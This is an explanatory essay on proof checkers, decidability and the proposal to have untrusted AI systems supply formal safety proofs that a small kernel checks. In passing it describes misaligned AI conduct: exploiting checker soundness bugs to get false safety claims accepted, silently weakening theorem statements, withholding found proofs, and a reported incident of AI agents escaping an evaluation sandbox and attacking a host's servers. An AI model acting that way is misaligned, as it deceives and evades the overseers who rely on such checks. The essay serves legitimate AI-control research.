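# Can a small trusted proof checker certify machine-generated safety proofs?

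## Formulas, proofs and kernels

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof of it, and reports whether every step of the proof follows a fixed set of logical rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Mathematicians use proof checkers on arguments too long or intricate for referees to follow, and engineers use them on proofs that a chip or program behaves as its designers intended. Some AI safety researchers propose letting untrusted AI systems write proofs that a program, machine or planned action is safe, and relying on a small checker to reject invalid proofs.

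Formal proofs have been rare for decades because they take so much labour to write, and AI systems have begun to remove that obstacle. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a compiler that has been proved correct, describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of the compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer told the agent what to do next, explained the reasoning in plain English where it got stuck, and wrote no proof code. How much to trust such a proof depends on exactly what a proof checker checks.

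### The vocabulary

Formal logic uses a language whose grammar is exact enough for a machine to process. A *formula* is a string of symbols that obeys the grammar and states something, such as p → q, which means "p implies q". An *axiom* is a formula that the system accepts without proof. An *inference rule* lets one derive a new formula from formulas of certain forms. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B, for any formulas A and B. A small set of rules covers a lot of reasoning. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* fits Gentzen's 1934 rules for "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists" into one small table.

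HOL is a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) that began as a tool for reasoning about hardware. Its tutorial defines *proof* and *theorem* as logicians do. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and the last formula in the list is a theorem. Whether a formula is a theorem therefore depends on the system's axioms and rules. If the axioms misdescribe their subject, some of the theorems may misdescribe it too.

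A question is *decidable* if some program always stops with the correct yes or no answer, whatever the input. It is decidable whether a given list of formulas is a proof of a given formula, because a program can test each entry in turn, but it is in general undecidable whether a formula has a proof. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn compared a program that searches for proofs to an automated professor and a program that checks them to an automated student. The professor has the harder job but may choose his topics, while the student has to handle whatever he is given.

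For a machine or a program, the formula to prove is a *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A lift's specification might be that for every moment t, if the lift is moving at t, then its doors are closed at t. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes formal verification as proving that a model of the system, written in the same formal language, satisfies the specification.

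### A kernel at work

The *kernel* is the only part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. The five-line proof below illustrates what it does. The proof derives r from the hypotheses p, p → q and q → r. It follows Metamath's *Theorem mp2b*, an entry in a public library of machine-checked proofs.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | hypothesis |
| 2 | p → q | hypothesis |
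| 3 | q | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | q → r | hypothesis |
| 5 | r | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

To check this proof, a kernel needs the list of permitted hypotheses, the goal r, and one rule. At lines 1, 2 and 4, it looks the formula up in the list of hypotheses. At line 3, it retrieves the two cited lines and checks that line 2 is an implication, that its left side is the same string as line 1, and that its right side is the same string as line 3. It runs the same tests at line 5 with q and q → r. Finally, it checks that the last formula matches the goal r and accepts the proof.

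If line 5 cited lines 1 and 4 instead, the kernel would reject the proof. Line 4 is still an implication with r on its right side, but its left side is q and line 1 is p, so the two strings differ. The altered proof contains no false line, and r still follows from the hypotheses. Any reader could repair the citation, but a kernel makes no repairs. Its rejection means that this list is not a proof of r, though some other list might be.

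The kernel needs no information about what p, q and r stand for. De Bruijn contrasted this with a program that referees chess games, which stores the position on the board and tests each move against it. A program that checks mathematics has no board, only the earlier lines and the rules for adding another.

Without the final comparison with the goal, a writer could delete line 5 and submit the other four lines, all of them valid, as a proof of r. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a similar failure, from a 2026 audit of a sibling program. It is part of the documentation for Peano Lab, a teaching system whose whole checker takes 234 lines of Python. Four defects together had let the sibling program announce a proof of a formula it had not proved, because it treated its proof-building component's report of success as final. Peano Lab now stores the user's original formula separately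 and runs the independent check against it.

The conclusion r also rests on three hypotheses, and a further rule makes this dependence explicit. If B follows from A together with other assumptions, then A → B follows from those other assumptions alone. Three applications of the rule turn the five lines into a proof of p → ((p → q) → ((q → r) → r)), which depends on no hypotheses. Concluding r from it still requires p, p → q and q → r. A proof that a lift is safe has the same structure. It may show that, if the sensors report correctly and the brakes hold, the doors are closed whenever the lift moves.

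### Two classic designs

Nobody writes proofs of any size at the level of the table above. Paulson cites a calculation that the number 1, as defined by the Bourbaki group of mathematicians, expands to 4,523,659,424,929 symbols. Users therefore write short scripts that call *tactics*, programs that look for the detailed steps. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, calls the script the *proof document* and the low-level construction in the rules of the logic the *proof object*. The *front end* is all the software between the two, which turns what a person or an AI writes into something a kernel can check. It is large, changes often and has bugs. The two classic designs are different ways to stop those bugs from producing a false theorem.

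Both go back about half a century. De Bruijn designed Automath around 1967. According to the *aut 4.1 manual*, written for a later Automath checker, it is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify them. In the early 1970s de Bruijn's colleague L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath and checked it. Robin Milner built his first proof checker at Stanford in 1972, but it soon ran out of memory because it kept every proof in full and its computer could address little more than a megabyte. After moving to Edinburgh, he designed a successor, Edinburgh LCF. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, it carried out the steps of a proof without recording them, like a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts to make room.

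The *de Bruijn criterion* applies to systems that store the proof object. Barendregt and Wiedijk define it as the possibility of independent checking by a small program. They argue that although the proof may fill megabytes, the program only has to check that each step obeys one of a small number of rules, so a logician can read the whole program. A sceptic who distrusts the proof assistant, its makers and the proof's author can write another checker and run it on the same file. According to Paulson, the sceptic then has to trust only that checker and the logic itself. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that many systems of this type let the checker carry out certain calculations instead of reading a proof of each step, which makes it less simple than a checker that only compares strings.

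In the *LCF design* the protection comes from the programming language. The kernel defines a type of data called "theorem", and the language's type system ensures that only the kernel's own functions can create a value of that type. Each function implements an axiom or an inference rule. In such a system the five-line proof becomes five function calls:

```
th1 = assume (p)
th2 = assume (p → q)
th3 = modus_ponens (th2, th1)
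th4 = assume (q → r)
th5 = modus_ponens (th4, th3)
```

If the last call were `modus_ponens (th4, th1)`, the function would stop with an error and create no theorem. Harrison (2001), in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, shows a miniature kernel for reasoning about equations in which only six functions can create theorems. One of them, `axiom`, fails if its input is not an equation. Tactics are outside the kernel, and Paulson (2012) writes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* that a faulty one wastes the user's time but does not violate soundness. It may produce a theorem the user didn't want, or none, but any theorem it produces is constructed by the kernel.

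An LCF system leaves no proof for an outsider to recheck, so the user has to trust the kernel that ran and the programming language that prevented other code from creating theorems without it. Paulson's system, Isabelle, also allows trusted outside programs to create theorems. It tracks every use of them, but each one adds to what the user must trust. One wrong inference function in an LCF kernel, or one wrong case in a checker of proof objects, can make the system certify false theorems. With contradictory axioms, either design will certify anything.

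Paulson is impatient with people who look down on systems that do not store proofs. He points out that an independent checker is itself a lot of code. He would also like proofs to be readable, so that a mathematician can follow the argument without trusting any program. He says it smacks of paranoia to defend against a contractor who cheats on a verification and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the system displays formulas.

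That was a fair view when most formal proofs came from colleagues. The reference manual of Lean, a proof assistant now popular among mathematicians, is stricter and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. A Lean proof can contain code that runs while the system processes it, and a hostile author could use that code to compromise the user's machine. For high-risk cases, which include "unaligned AI", the manual recommends processing the submission in a sealed environment, exporting the proof object, and rechecking it outside with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. This procedure applies the de Bruijn criterion. A stored proof object has a clear advantage when the author is an untrusted AI, because the checker can treat it as data and need not run any of the author's code.

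### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue for applying all this to AI. They address the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that would match or surpass people in all areas, might be misaligned, with aims at odds with those of its builders. Tegmark and Omohundro would require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Such proofs, they write, can be "precisely validated independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them".

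They argue that proofs are easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, so finding one can take great ingenuity, and they would give that task to AI. Checking a finished proof takes little computation. They cite a Metamath verifier that consists of 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Humans would still write the specification, with AI assistance.

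This is logically sound. The tests that accepted line 3 above used only two cited lines and one rule, so they would have given the same result whether a student or a hostile machine had written the lines. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and say that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. That holds if the checker is correct and the logic's axioms are true, but even then the checker certifies only the formula it received.

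The checker is itself a program, so it may have a *soundness bug*, a defect that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A misaligned AI could use such a bug to get a false safety claim accepted, which the scheme is meant to prevent. Even a flawless checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong formula. Paulson ranks this as the most important concern, and the compiler developer's essay warns that language models can silently weaken a theorem statement to make it easier to prove. Even the right formula describes a mathematical model of a lift, a program or an AI system. Paulson observes that no model can include every detail of the real world, so the real system may fail in a way that the model leaves out.

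## Why theorems can be undecidable while proofs are checkable

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that any program that tries to sort the formulas of arithmetic into theorems and non-theorems will give a wrong answer, or never answer, for some of them. This limits de Bruijn's automated professor, the program that searches for proofs, but checking a finished proof is still easy. The proposal to trust AI-written safety proofs relies on this difference, which also makes a well-known argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI look much weaker.

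### The decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for all" and "there exists". A formula is *valid* if it is true whatever its other symbols stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alonzo Church* (2021), people felt that such a procedure would make mathematics completely mechanical, at least in principle. Nobody knew how to prove that no such procedure existed, if that was the case.

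Proving that no mechanical procedure can solve a problem requires an exact definition of "mechanical procedure". In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church proposed a definition and gave an example of a problem that no such procedure solves. Turing started from what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and described an abstract machine that does the same with symbols on an endless tape. The two definitions cover the same functions. Church came to think Turing's was better because its connection with ordinary calculation was immediately obvious.

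The easiest introduction to these results is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose that a program H always answered this correctly. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H answers "yes", D loops forever, and if H answers "no", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist. Turing's own version was about whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem.

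Theoremhood in arithmetic is undecidable because arithmetic formulas can describe computations. For any program P, the formula "there is a number that encodes a complete run of P" means that P stops. If P does stop, the formula can be proved by writing out the run and checking each step. If P never stops, the formula is false, so it has no proof in a system whose theorems are all true. A program that could tell theorems from non-theorems would therefore also solve the halting problem.

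This version of the argument assumes that every theorem is true. Church assumed less, and in the same year J. Barkley Rosser assumed only *consistency*, meaning that the system does not prove a contradiction. In 1953 Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson extended the result to every consistent system that has a decidable set of axioms and includes a small core now called Robinson arithmetic.

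Robinson arithmetic also gives a short proof that the answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question is no. It has finitely many axioms, so one can join them with "and" into a single formula Q. A formula A is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic exactly when Q → A is valid. A program that could decide validity could therefore decide which formulas are theorems of Robinson arithmetic, and no program can do that.

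### Why checking is different

"P stops" is an *existential claim* (Σ1), which means a claim that at least one thing passes a decidable check. Here, that thing is a number of steps after which P has stopped. One example proves an existential claim. A *universal claim* (Π1) is a claim that every case passes a decidable check. One counterexample refutes it, but a list of passed cases proves it only if we know the list is complete.

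"A is a theorem" is an existential claim, because it means that some list of formulas is a proof of A. A program can generate all possible lists, shortest first, and check each one. If A is a theorem, the program eventually reaches a proof. Otherwise it runs forever, and an observer can't tell at any stage whether a proof is still to come.

"This list is a proof of A" concerns one finite object, and a program can work out in advance how many comparisons it will need at most. Suppose the five-line proof of r in the previous section had cited no earlier lines. At line 5 the kernel would have had to try every ordered pair of the four earlier lines, which is sixteen pairs, and then stop. (Kernels for richer logics sometimes settle for a check that fails on certain valid proofs.)

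In *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (1956), Church argued that a formal language needs this property to be a language at all, because a language has to serve communication and fails to do so if its users have no mechanical test to apply. Elsewhere he described the problem that proofs would have without such a test. A reader might accept all the axioms and rules but still doubt a theorem because he doubted that its alleged proof was a proof. He could fairly ask for a further proof that it was, and Church held that this supplement should then count as part of the whole proof. Unless a mechanical test was available at some point, the reader could keep asking for further proofs.

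The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics find Church's philosophical arguments for requiring proofs to be checkable unconvincing. The practical argument is stronger when the proof comes from an untrusted AI. If people needed a further argument from the same AI before they could accept its proof, the checker would not protect them.

### Theories that a program can decide

Some parts of logic and mathematics are decidable. Propositional logic has letters such as p and q and connectives such as "and" and "implies", but no "for all" or "there exists". A program can decide whether one of its formulas is a theorem by trying every combination of true and false for the letters. The formula p → ((p → q) → ((q → r) → r)) has three letters, so there are eight combinations. It is true in all eight, so the program can conclude that it is a theorem without looking for a proof. The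 number of combinations doubles with each extra letter, so a formula with 300 letters has about 10^90 of them. There are much better methods than trying them all, but a decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice.

Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable. A typical statement in it is that for every x there is a y such that x equals y + y or y + y + 1. A decision procedure can remove "for all" and "there exists" one at a time, replacing them with equivalent conditions about sizes and remainders. This leaves only comparisons between particular numbers, which a computer can evaluate. If multiplication is added, formulas can encode whole runs of programs, so deciding every statement would require solving the halting problem.

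Presburger's axioms also prove or refute every statement in their language. In any consistent system like that, a program can decide whether a statement A is a theorem by searching for a proof of A and a proof of "not A" at the same time, since one search must succeed. No program can do this for full arithmetic, so a consistent system for full arithmetic must leave some statements neither proved nor refuted. Kurt Gödel had reached this conclusion by a different argument in 1931.

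### No computable limit on proof length

One might hope to rescue the search for proofs by working out when to stop. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Then the following procedure would decide whether a formula A is a theorem:

1. Count the symbols in A and compute f of that number.
2. Generate every string of at most that many symbols. The alphabet is finite, so there are finitely many.
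3. Run the proof checker on each string.
4. Answer "yes" if one of them is a proof of A, and "no" otherwise.

Such a procedure would always stop and always be right, but Church and Turing proved that none exists, so there is no such f. For any computable function, some theorems have no proof within the limit it sets. For example, f(n) = 2^(2^n) allows a formula of seven symbols a proof of 2^128 symbols, far more than any computer could store, yet some theorems have no proof as short as this function requires.

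For each n, there is a length limit within which every theorem with n symbols has a proof. Only finitely many theorems have n symbols, and each has a shortest proof, so the limit is the length of the longest of these proofs. But no program can compute this limit, or an upper bound on it, for every n.

So even a fast checker, like the one Tegmark and Omohundro cite, may have to check an enormous proof of a short safety claim. But the argument gives no reason to think that useful safety theorems need such long proofs. If engineers design a system with its proof in mind, the proof may well be manageably short, and they can find out by trying to produce it.

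### When an AI prover gives up

Suppose an AI system tries to prove a formula a hundred thousand times and then reports that no proof exists. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows why nobody should rely on that report, however capable the system is. The preprint uses the classical results above and adds a proposition about what Kang and Kim call proposers.

A proposer is any computable rule that takes a problem and lists candidate answers in order. A second computable rule sets how many candidates to try. The search returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check, and "no" if none does within the limit. Every "yes" is correct because a candidate has passed the check. But if the underlying question is undecidable, as is the question of whether a statement is a theorem, the search returns "no" on infinitely many problems that have a valid answer.

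If the search wrongly answered "no" on only finitely many problems, one could put those problems in a table and write a program that looks in the table first and otherwise runs the search. This program would always stop with the right answer, so the question would be decidable after all.

This argument applies however the proposer chooses its candidates, whether it is a program that tries strings in alphabetical order or a model trained on every proof ever written. A better model will find more proofs within a given budget, but its "no" is still unreliable. This holds whether the search stops because its budget ran out or because the model predicts that further attempts are pointless. Kang and Kim count both as stopping rules. They also note that if someone knows a computable limit on the size of the answer, an exhaustive search up to that limit gives a trustworthy "no", but then the problems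 in question form a decidable class.

The proposition leaves open how often a "no" will be wrong. An excellent prover might be wrong about very few of the formulas anyone cares about, but it still could not supply finite evidence for a "no" the way it can for a "yes".

If an AI presents no proof that a system is safe, the system may be unsafe. It may also be safe, but the search missed the proof or none exists in the chosen formal system. Or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it, which looks the same from outside. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the action does not go ahead in any of these cases. Where doing nothing is safe, such failures reduce usefulness but cause no accidents.

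A search for faults is different because a wrong "no" can cause an accident. If a team of testers, or an AI working for them, looks for a way to break a system and misses one that exists, people may take the "no" as evidence of safety and switch the system on.

### Safety is a universal claim

In computer science, a *safety property* is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, building on work by Leslie Lamport in the 1970s, gave the standard account in 1985, in which the bad thing, if it happens, happens at an identifiable moment. Formally, suppose a decidable check runs program P on input x for s steps and reports whether a violation has occurred by then. "P is safe" means that the check finds no violation for any x and any s. This is a universal claim, while "P is unsafe" is an existential claim that can be proved with a single input that causes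 a violation.

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Each passed test covers one input and one length of run. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when AI agents escaped an isolated environment in which OpenAI was evaluating them. The agents then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but no test had covered the vulnerabilities the agents combined because nobody had known about them.

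No program can decide whether any given program is safe. Suppose Q is an unsafe lift controller that eventually opens the doors between floors. For any program e, we can build a controller that first runs e in a sealed simulation and then, if e stops, runs Q. The doors eventually open between floors if e stops, but stay shut if it doesn't, because Q never starts. The new controller is therefore unsafe exactly when e stops, so a program that could judge the safety of every controller would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This assumes that the simulation neither opens the doors nor prevents Q from opening them later. Textbooks use the same construction to prove Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

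This result is about a single procedure that has to be right about every program. It leaves open whether a particular program has a proof of safety, and many do. Take a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, with the requirement that it must never equal 7. A tester could watch it for a million steps and still have nothing to report about the next one. A proof covers every step at once by means of an *invariant*, a property that the counter always has. The invariant here is "the counter is even":

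- The counter is even at the start, because 0 is even.
- Each step keeps it even, because an even number plus 2 is even.
- An even counter is not 7, because 7 is odd.

The first two lines show by induction that the counter is even after any number of steps, and the third then rules out a violation, so nobody has to follow a run of the program. If the counter started at 1 instead, no invariant would work, and the three-step run 1, 3, 5, 7 would prove the program unsafe.

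The hard part is finding the invariant, and an untrusted AI can do this work. The requirement itself, "the counter is not 7", is true at every step but too weak to be the invariant. The second line of the proof fails for it because 5 is not 7 but 5 + 2 is. The counter never reaches 5, but "not 7" does not rule that out. The proof needs a stronger property that each step preserves, and for a real program this property may have hundreds of parts.

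The counter is also an easy case because its requirement is decidable. After t steps its value is t + t, so the requirement is that t + t is never 7. This is a statement of Presburger arithmetic, which a program can decide without help. Most programs worth verifying do not fit so neatly into a decidable theory, so someone has to search for a proof without a guarantee of finding one.

### Why consistency is enough

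A safety proof is useful only if what it proves is true. For a universal claim, consistency of the formal system is enough to guarantee this, even if some of the system's other theorems are false. For example, if a consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic proves "for every t, the counter is not 7 after t steps", then the counter is never 7.

1. Suppose this theorem is false. Then there is a particular number k such that the counter is 7 after k steps.
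2. "The counter is 7 after k steps" is then a true statement about a finite calculation. T can prove it by carrying out the k additions.
3. T also proves "the counter is not 7 after k steps", because that is one instance of the theorem.
4. So T proves a contradiction, and is inconsistent.

Therefore, if T is consistent, the theorem is true. The same argument works for any program and any violation that a decidable check can detect, and Kang and Kim state it in this general form.

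Consistency does not guarantee that a proved existential claim is true. A consistent system can prove "P stops" about a program that never stops, because no finite calculation contradicts the theorem. This matters when writing specifications. "The doors never open while the lift is moving" is a universal claim, so consistency is enough. Consistency is not enough for "Every call is followed at some point by the lift's arrival", because this claims that an arrival time exists but sets no limit on it. "The lift arrives within sixty seconds of every call" is universal, since watching the lift for sixty seconds decides each case.

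By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so we have to assume that T is consistent or prove it in a stronger system. Kang and Kim list consistency among four things that a safety proof leaves open, but they still see a gain, because all programs with proofs in T rely on the same claim that T is consistent, and logicians have had about a century to look for a contradiction. Without proofs, each new program comes with a new universal claim that only tests support.

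### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Its construction works like the lift controller. A program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and, if the machine stops, performs an operation that harms people. Any program that could always determine whether another program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

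So far this concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that, because the machine and the world it acts in are arbitrarily complex, the machine must be able to simulate any program on any input and must have at least one harmful operation available to it. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond that conclusion. The article itself points out that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable.

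Researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre on existential risk, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. They add that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They also reject the extra assumption that an AI would run arbitrary subroutines, because engineers could build one that does not. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

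Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but the example has since become evidence for the other side. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape among all machines that have the same number of internal states and eventually stop. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size, but people have identified them for particular sizes by proving things about particular machines. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because researchers believed that about 40 machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the case with a proof that the proof assistant Coq checked. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Tristan Hume used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 258 of the 260 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in a proof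 about the four-state case.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification useless here because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence that is to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a more serious objection than the theorem, but it is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the theorem. A general-purpose language does not in itself prevent proof. An operating system runs whatever programs its users install, and nobody can predict what all of them will do. A proof that the operating system never lets one program write to another's memory can still cover them all, because it is about the operating system's own checks.

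*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned with a given standard. It concludes that developers should start from a finite set of components proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than try to certify arbitrary AIs after the fact. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

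The main example from Melo and colleagues is a filter built around a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and checks whether the output is acceptable. If the judge accepts the AI's output, the filter releases it. Otherwise, the filter releases a substitute that the judge is known to accept. Every released output therefore passes the judge, however the AI behaves. The proof assumes only that the AI always finishes, since otherwise there is no output to judge. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. An AI agent that calls such a network in a loop may not, so they propose building in a point at which it has to stop.

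Halting alone does not make the other properties of a system decidable, although they write that it does. Suppose a program reads a number n, simulates a machine e for n steps, and prints a forbidden word if e has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it is safe only if e never stops, so no general procedure can decide whether such programs are safe. Deciding safety also requires a limit on the size of the input. With inputs of L bits there are 2^L cases, and a program can in principle try them all. The filter avoids this problem because it checks each output as it comes.

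The filter is also only as reliable as its judge. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge exists and concede that defining it is the main practical difficulty. They report no experiments and describe their article as a restatement of established theorems in terms of AI. The article shows that provable systems exist and gives a method for building more. It is still unknown whether any of them could do what people want from a superintelligence, and on that question the doubts that Alfonseca and colleagues have about verification still apply. Their theorem, though, doesn't affect the proof-checking proposal. It rules out a program that can judge every AI anyone might build, which a proof checker never has to do. The AI or its developers must supply a proof, and if they cannot, they can change the system until they can.

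### Finite memory

Kang and Kim agree that, strictly, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs without new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so we can decide whether it stops by following it until it either stops or repeats a state. Checking every state it can reach would also count as a proof, because the list of states would be complete.

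In practice nobody can do this check. One kilobyte of memory, or 8,000 bits, has about 10^2408 possible states, and ordinary computers have millions of times more memory than that. Melo and colleagues add that the computer doing the check would have to be much larger than the one under test, and would itself have to be checked by a still larger one. They suggest that designers aim for systems with about 2^80 states, rather than the 2^1,000,000 of a machine with one megabit of memory. For anything bigger, the defender can examine only a small part of the states and is in the same position as if there were infinitely many.

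In an eight-bit register, which holds the numbers 0 to 255, the counter goes from 254 back to 0, so it takes only 128 values and a computer can check them all in an instant. In a 64-bit register it takes 2^63 values, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 290 years. The proof by evenness avoids this check. It needs only one more line, to cover the step where the register overflows and the counter returns to 0, which is even. That line depends on the hardware. If the eight-bit register went back to zero after 254 rather than 255, adding 2 to 254 would give 1, and three steps later the counter would be at 7. The original proof would still be valid, but only for a counter that never overflows.

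## How real kernels check a proof, and where the check is approximate

The kernels described so far compare formulas symbol by symbol. Metamath works this way, and HOL Light, a small proof assistant in the LCF tradition, comes close. The kernels of Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) can also run a calculation in the middle of a proof and accept the step if both sides give the same result. This makes many proofs much shorter, but it requires a larger kernel, and in Lean's case no program can always decide correctly whether the two sides are equal under the system's rules.

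### 2 + 2 = 4, one step at a time

Write s(n) for the number after n, so that 2 abbreviates s(s(0)) and 4 abbreviates s(s(s(s(0)))). Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, define addition with two equations:

- 0 + y = y
- s(x) + y = s(x + y)

A step-by-step proof also needs two rules about equality. The successor rule derives s(a) = s(b) from a = b, and transitivity derives a = c from a = b and b = c.

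| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s(s(0)) + 2 = s(s(0) + 2) | second equation, with x = s(0) and y = 2 |
| 2 | s(0) + 2 = s(0 + 2) | second equation, with x = 0 and y = 2 |
| 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | first equation, with y = 2 |
| 4 | s(0 + 2) = s(2) | successor rule, line 3 |
| 5 | s(0) + 2 = s(2) | transitivity, lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | s(s(0) + 2) = s(s(2)) | successor rule, line 5 |
| 7 | s(s(0)) + 2 = s(s(2)) | transitivity, lines 1 and 6 |

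When the abbreviations are expanded, line 7 and 2 + 2 = 4 are the same string. To check line 1, the kernel substitutes s(0) for x and 2 for y in the second equation and compares the result with the line. The kernel never needs to compute 2 + 2.

Each unit in the first number adds three lines, so a proof of this kind about n + m takes 3n + 1 lines, and 1000 + 1000 = 2000 takes 3,001. Decimal or binary notation makes the proof much shorter. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel works out which steps a calculation needs and calls the kernel for each one, so the user doesn't see them. If that program has a bug, the proof fails.

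### 2 + 2 = 4 by computation

In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression whose *type* is the formula it proves, just as 2 is an expression whose type is "natural number". A proof of p → q is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q. Suppose a, b and c are proofs of p, p → q and q → r. The five-line proof of r from the first section is then the expression c(b(a)). The kernel computes that b(a) has type q and c(b(a)) has type r, then compares r with the goal. The faulty version of that proof becomes c(a), which the kernel rejects because c takes a proof of q and a is a proof of p.

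The basic proof about equality is *reflexivity*, written refl(x), which proves x = x for any x. The whole proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is refl(4). Its type is 4 = 4, which is a different string from the goal, but the kernel accepts it by the *conversion rule*, under which an expression of type A also has type B if A and B are *definitionally equal*. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel treats them as the same after computing them. Here the kernel applies the two equations for addition to 2 + 2 and gets s(1 + 2), then s(s(0 + 2)), then s(s(2)), which is 4. None of these steps appears in the proof, so a proof of 1000 + 1000 = 2000 is just as short.

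The kernel now does this work, so it needs an evaluator for recursive functions and a procedure for comparing expressions. *Definitional equality*, a chapter of an online guide to writing Lean checkers, describes the comparison procedure case by case. For example, f(a) equals g(b) if f equals g and a equals b. If no such rule applies directly, the kernel can replace a name with its definition or take a step of computation, then compare again.

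Counting in units would still be slow for large numbers, so Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic for them, which can use an outside library called GMP. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (September 2026), Lean requires GMP 6.3.0 or later because bugs in earlier versions can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases. So a short proof about large numbers can depend on a general-purpose arithmetic library, which a step-by-step checker does not need.

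### Why no program can decide definitional equality in Lean

*From formal proofs to mathematical proofs* (2008) explains that, in a type theory related to Rocq's, type checking is decidable if definitional equality is. If every computation stops, a program can decide definitional equality by fully evaluating both expressions and comparing the results. According to *Type theory and rewriting*, B. Barras formally proved in 1999 that type checking in Coq is decidable, assuming all its computations stop.

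Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves that definitional equality in Lean is undecidable. The proof uses two features of Lean that are each reasonable on their own.

The first is *proof irrelevance*: any two proofs of the same formula are definitionally equal. The second is a way to justify recursive functions. Call a number *accessible* if every smaller number is accessible. Then 0 is accessible because there are no smaller numbers, so 1 is accessible, and so on. A function that only calls itself on smaller numbers must therefore stop. In Lean, such a function can take a proof that its input is accessible and remove one layer of this proof with each call.

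Now replace "smaller" with "larger". No number is accessible in this sense, because there is always a larger one. But a proof can still start from the assumption h that 0 is accessible, just as a proof by contradiction starts from a false assumption. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, takes a Turing machine M and defines a function f under this assumption:

- f(n) = f(n + 1) if M runs for at least n steps
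- f(n) = 0 otherwise

If M stops, then f(0) unfolds to f(1), f(2) and so on until n exceeds the number of steps M takes, and the result is 0. If M never stops, the unfolding never ends. f(0) is therefore definitionally equal to 0 exactly when M stops, so a program that could decide definitional equality would solve the halting problem.

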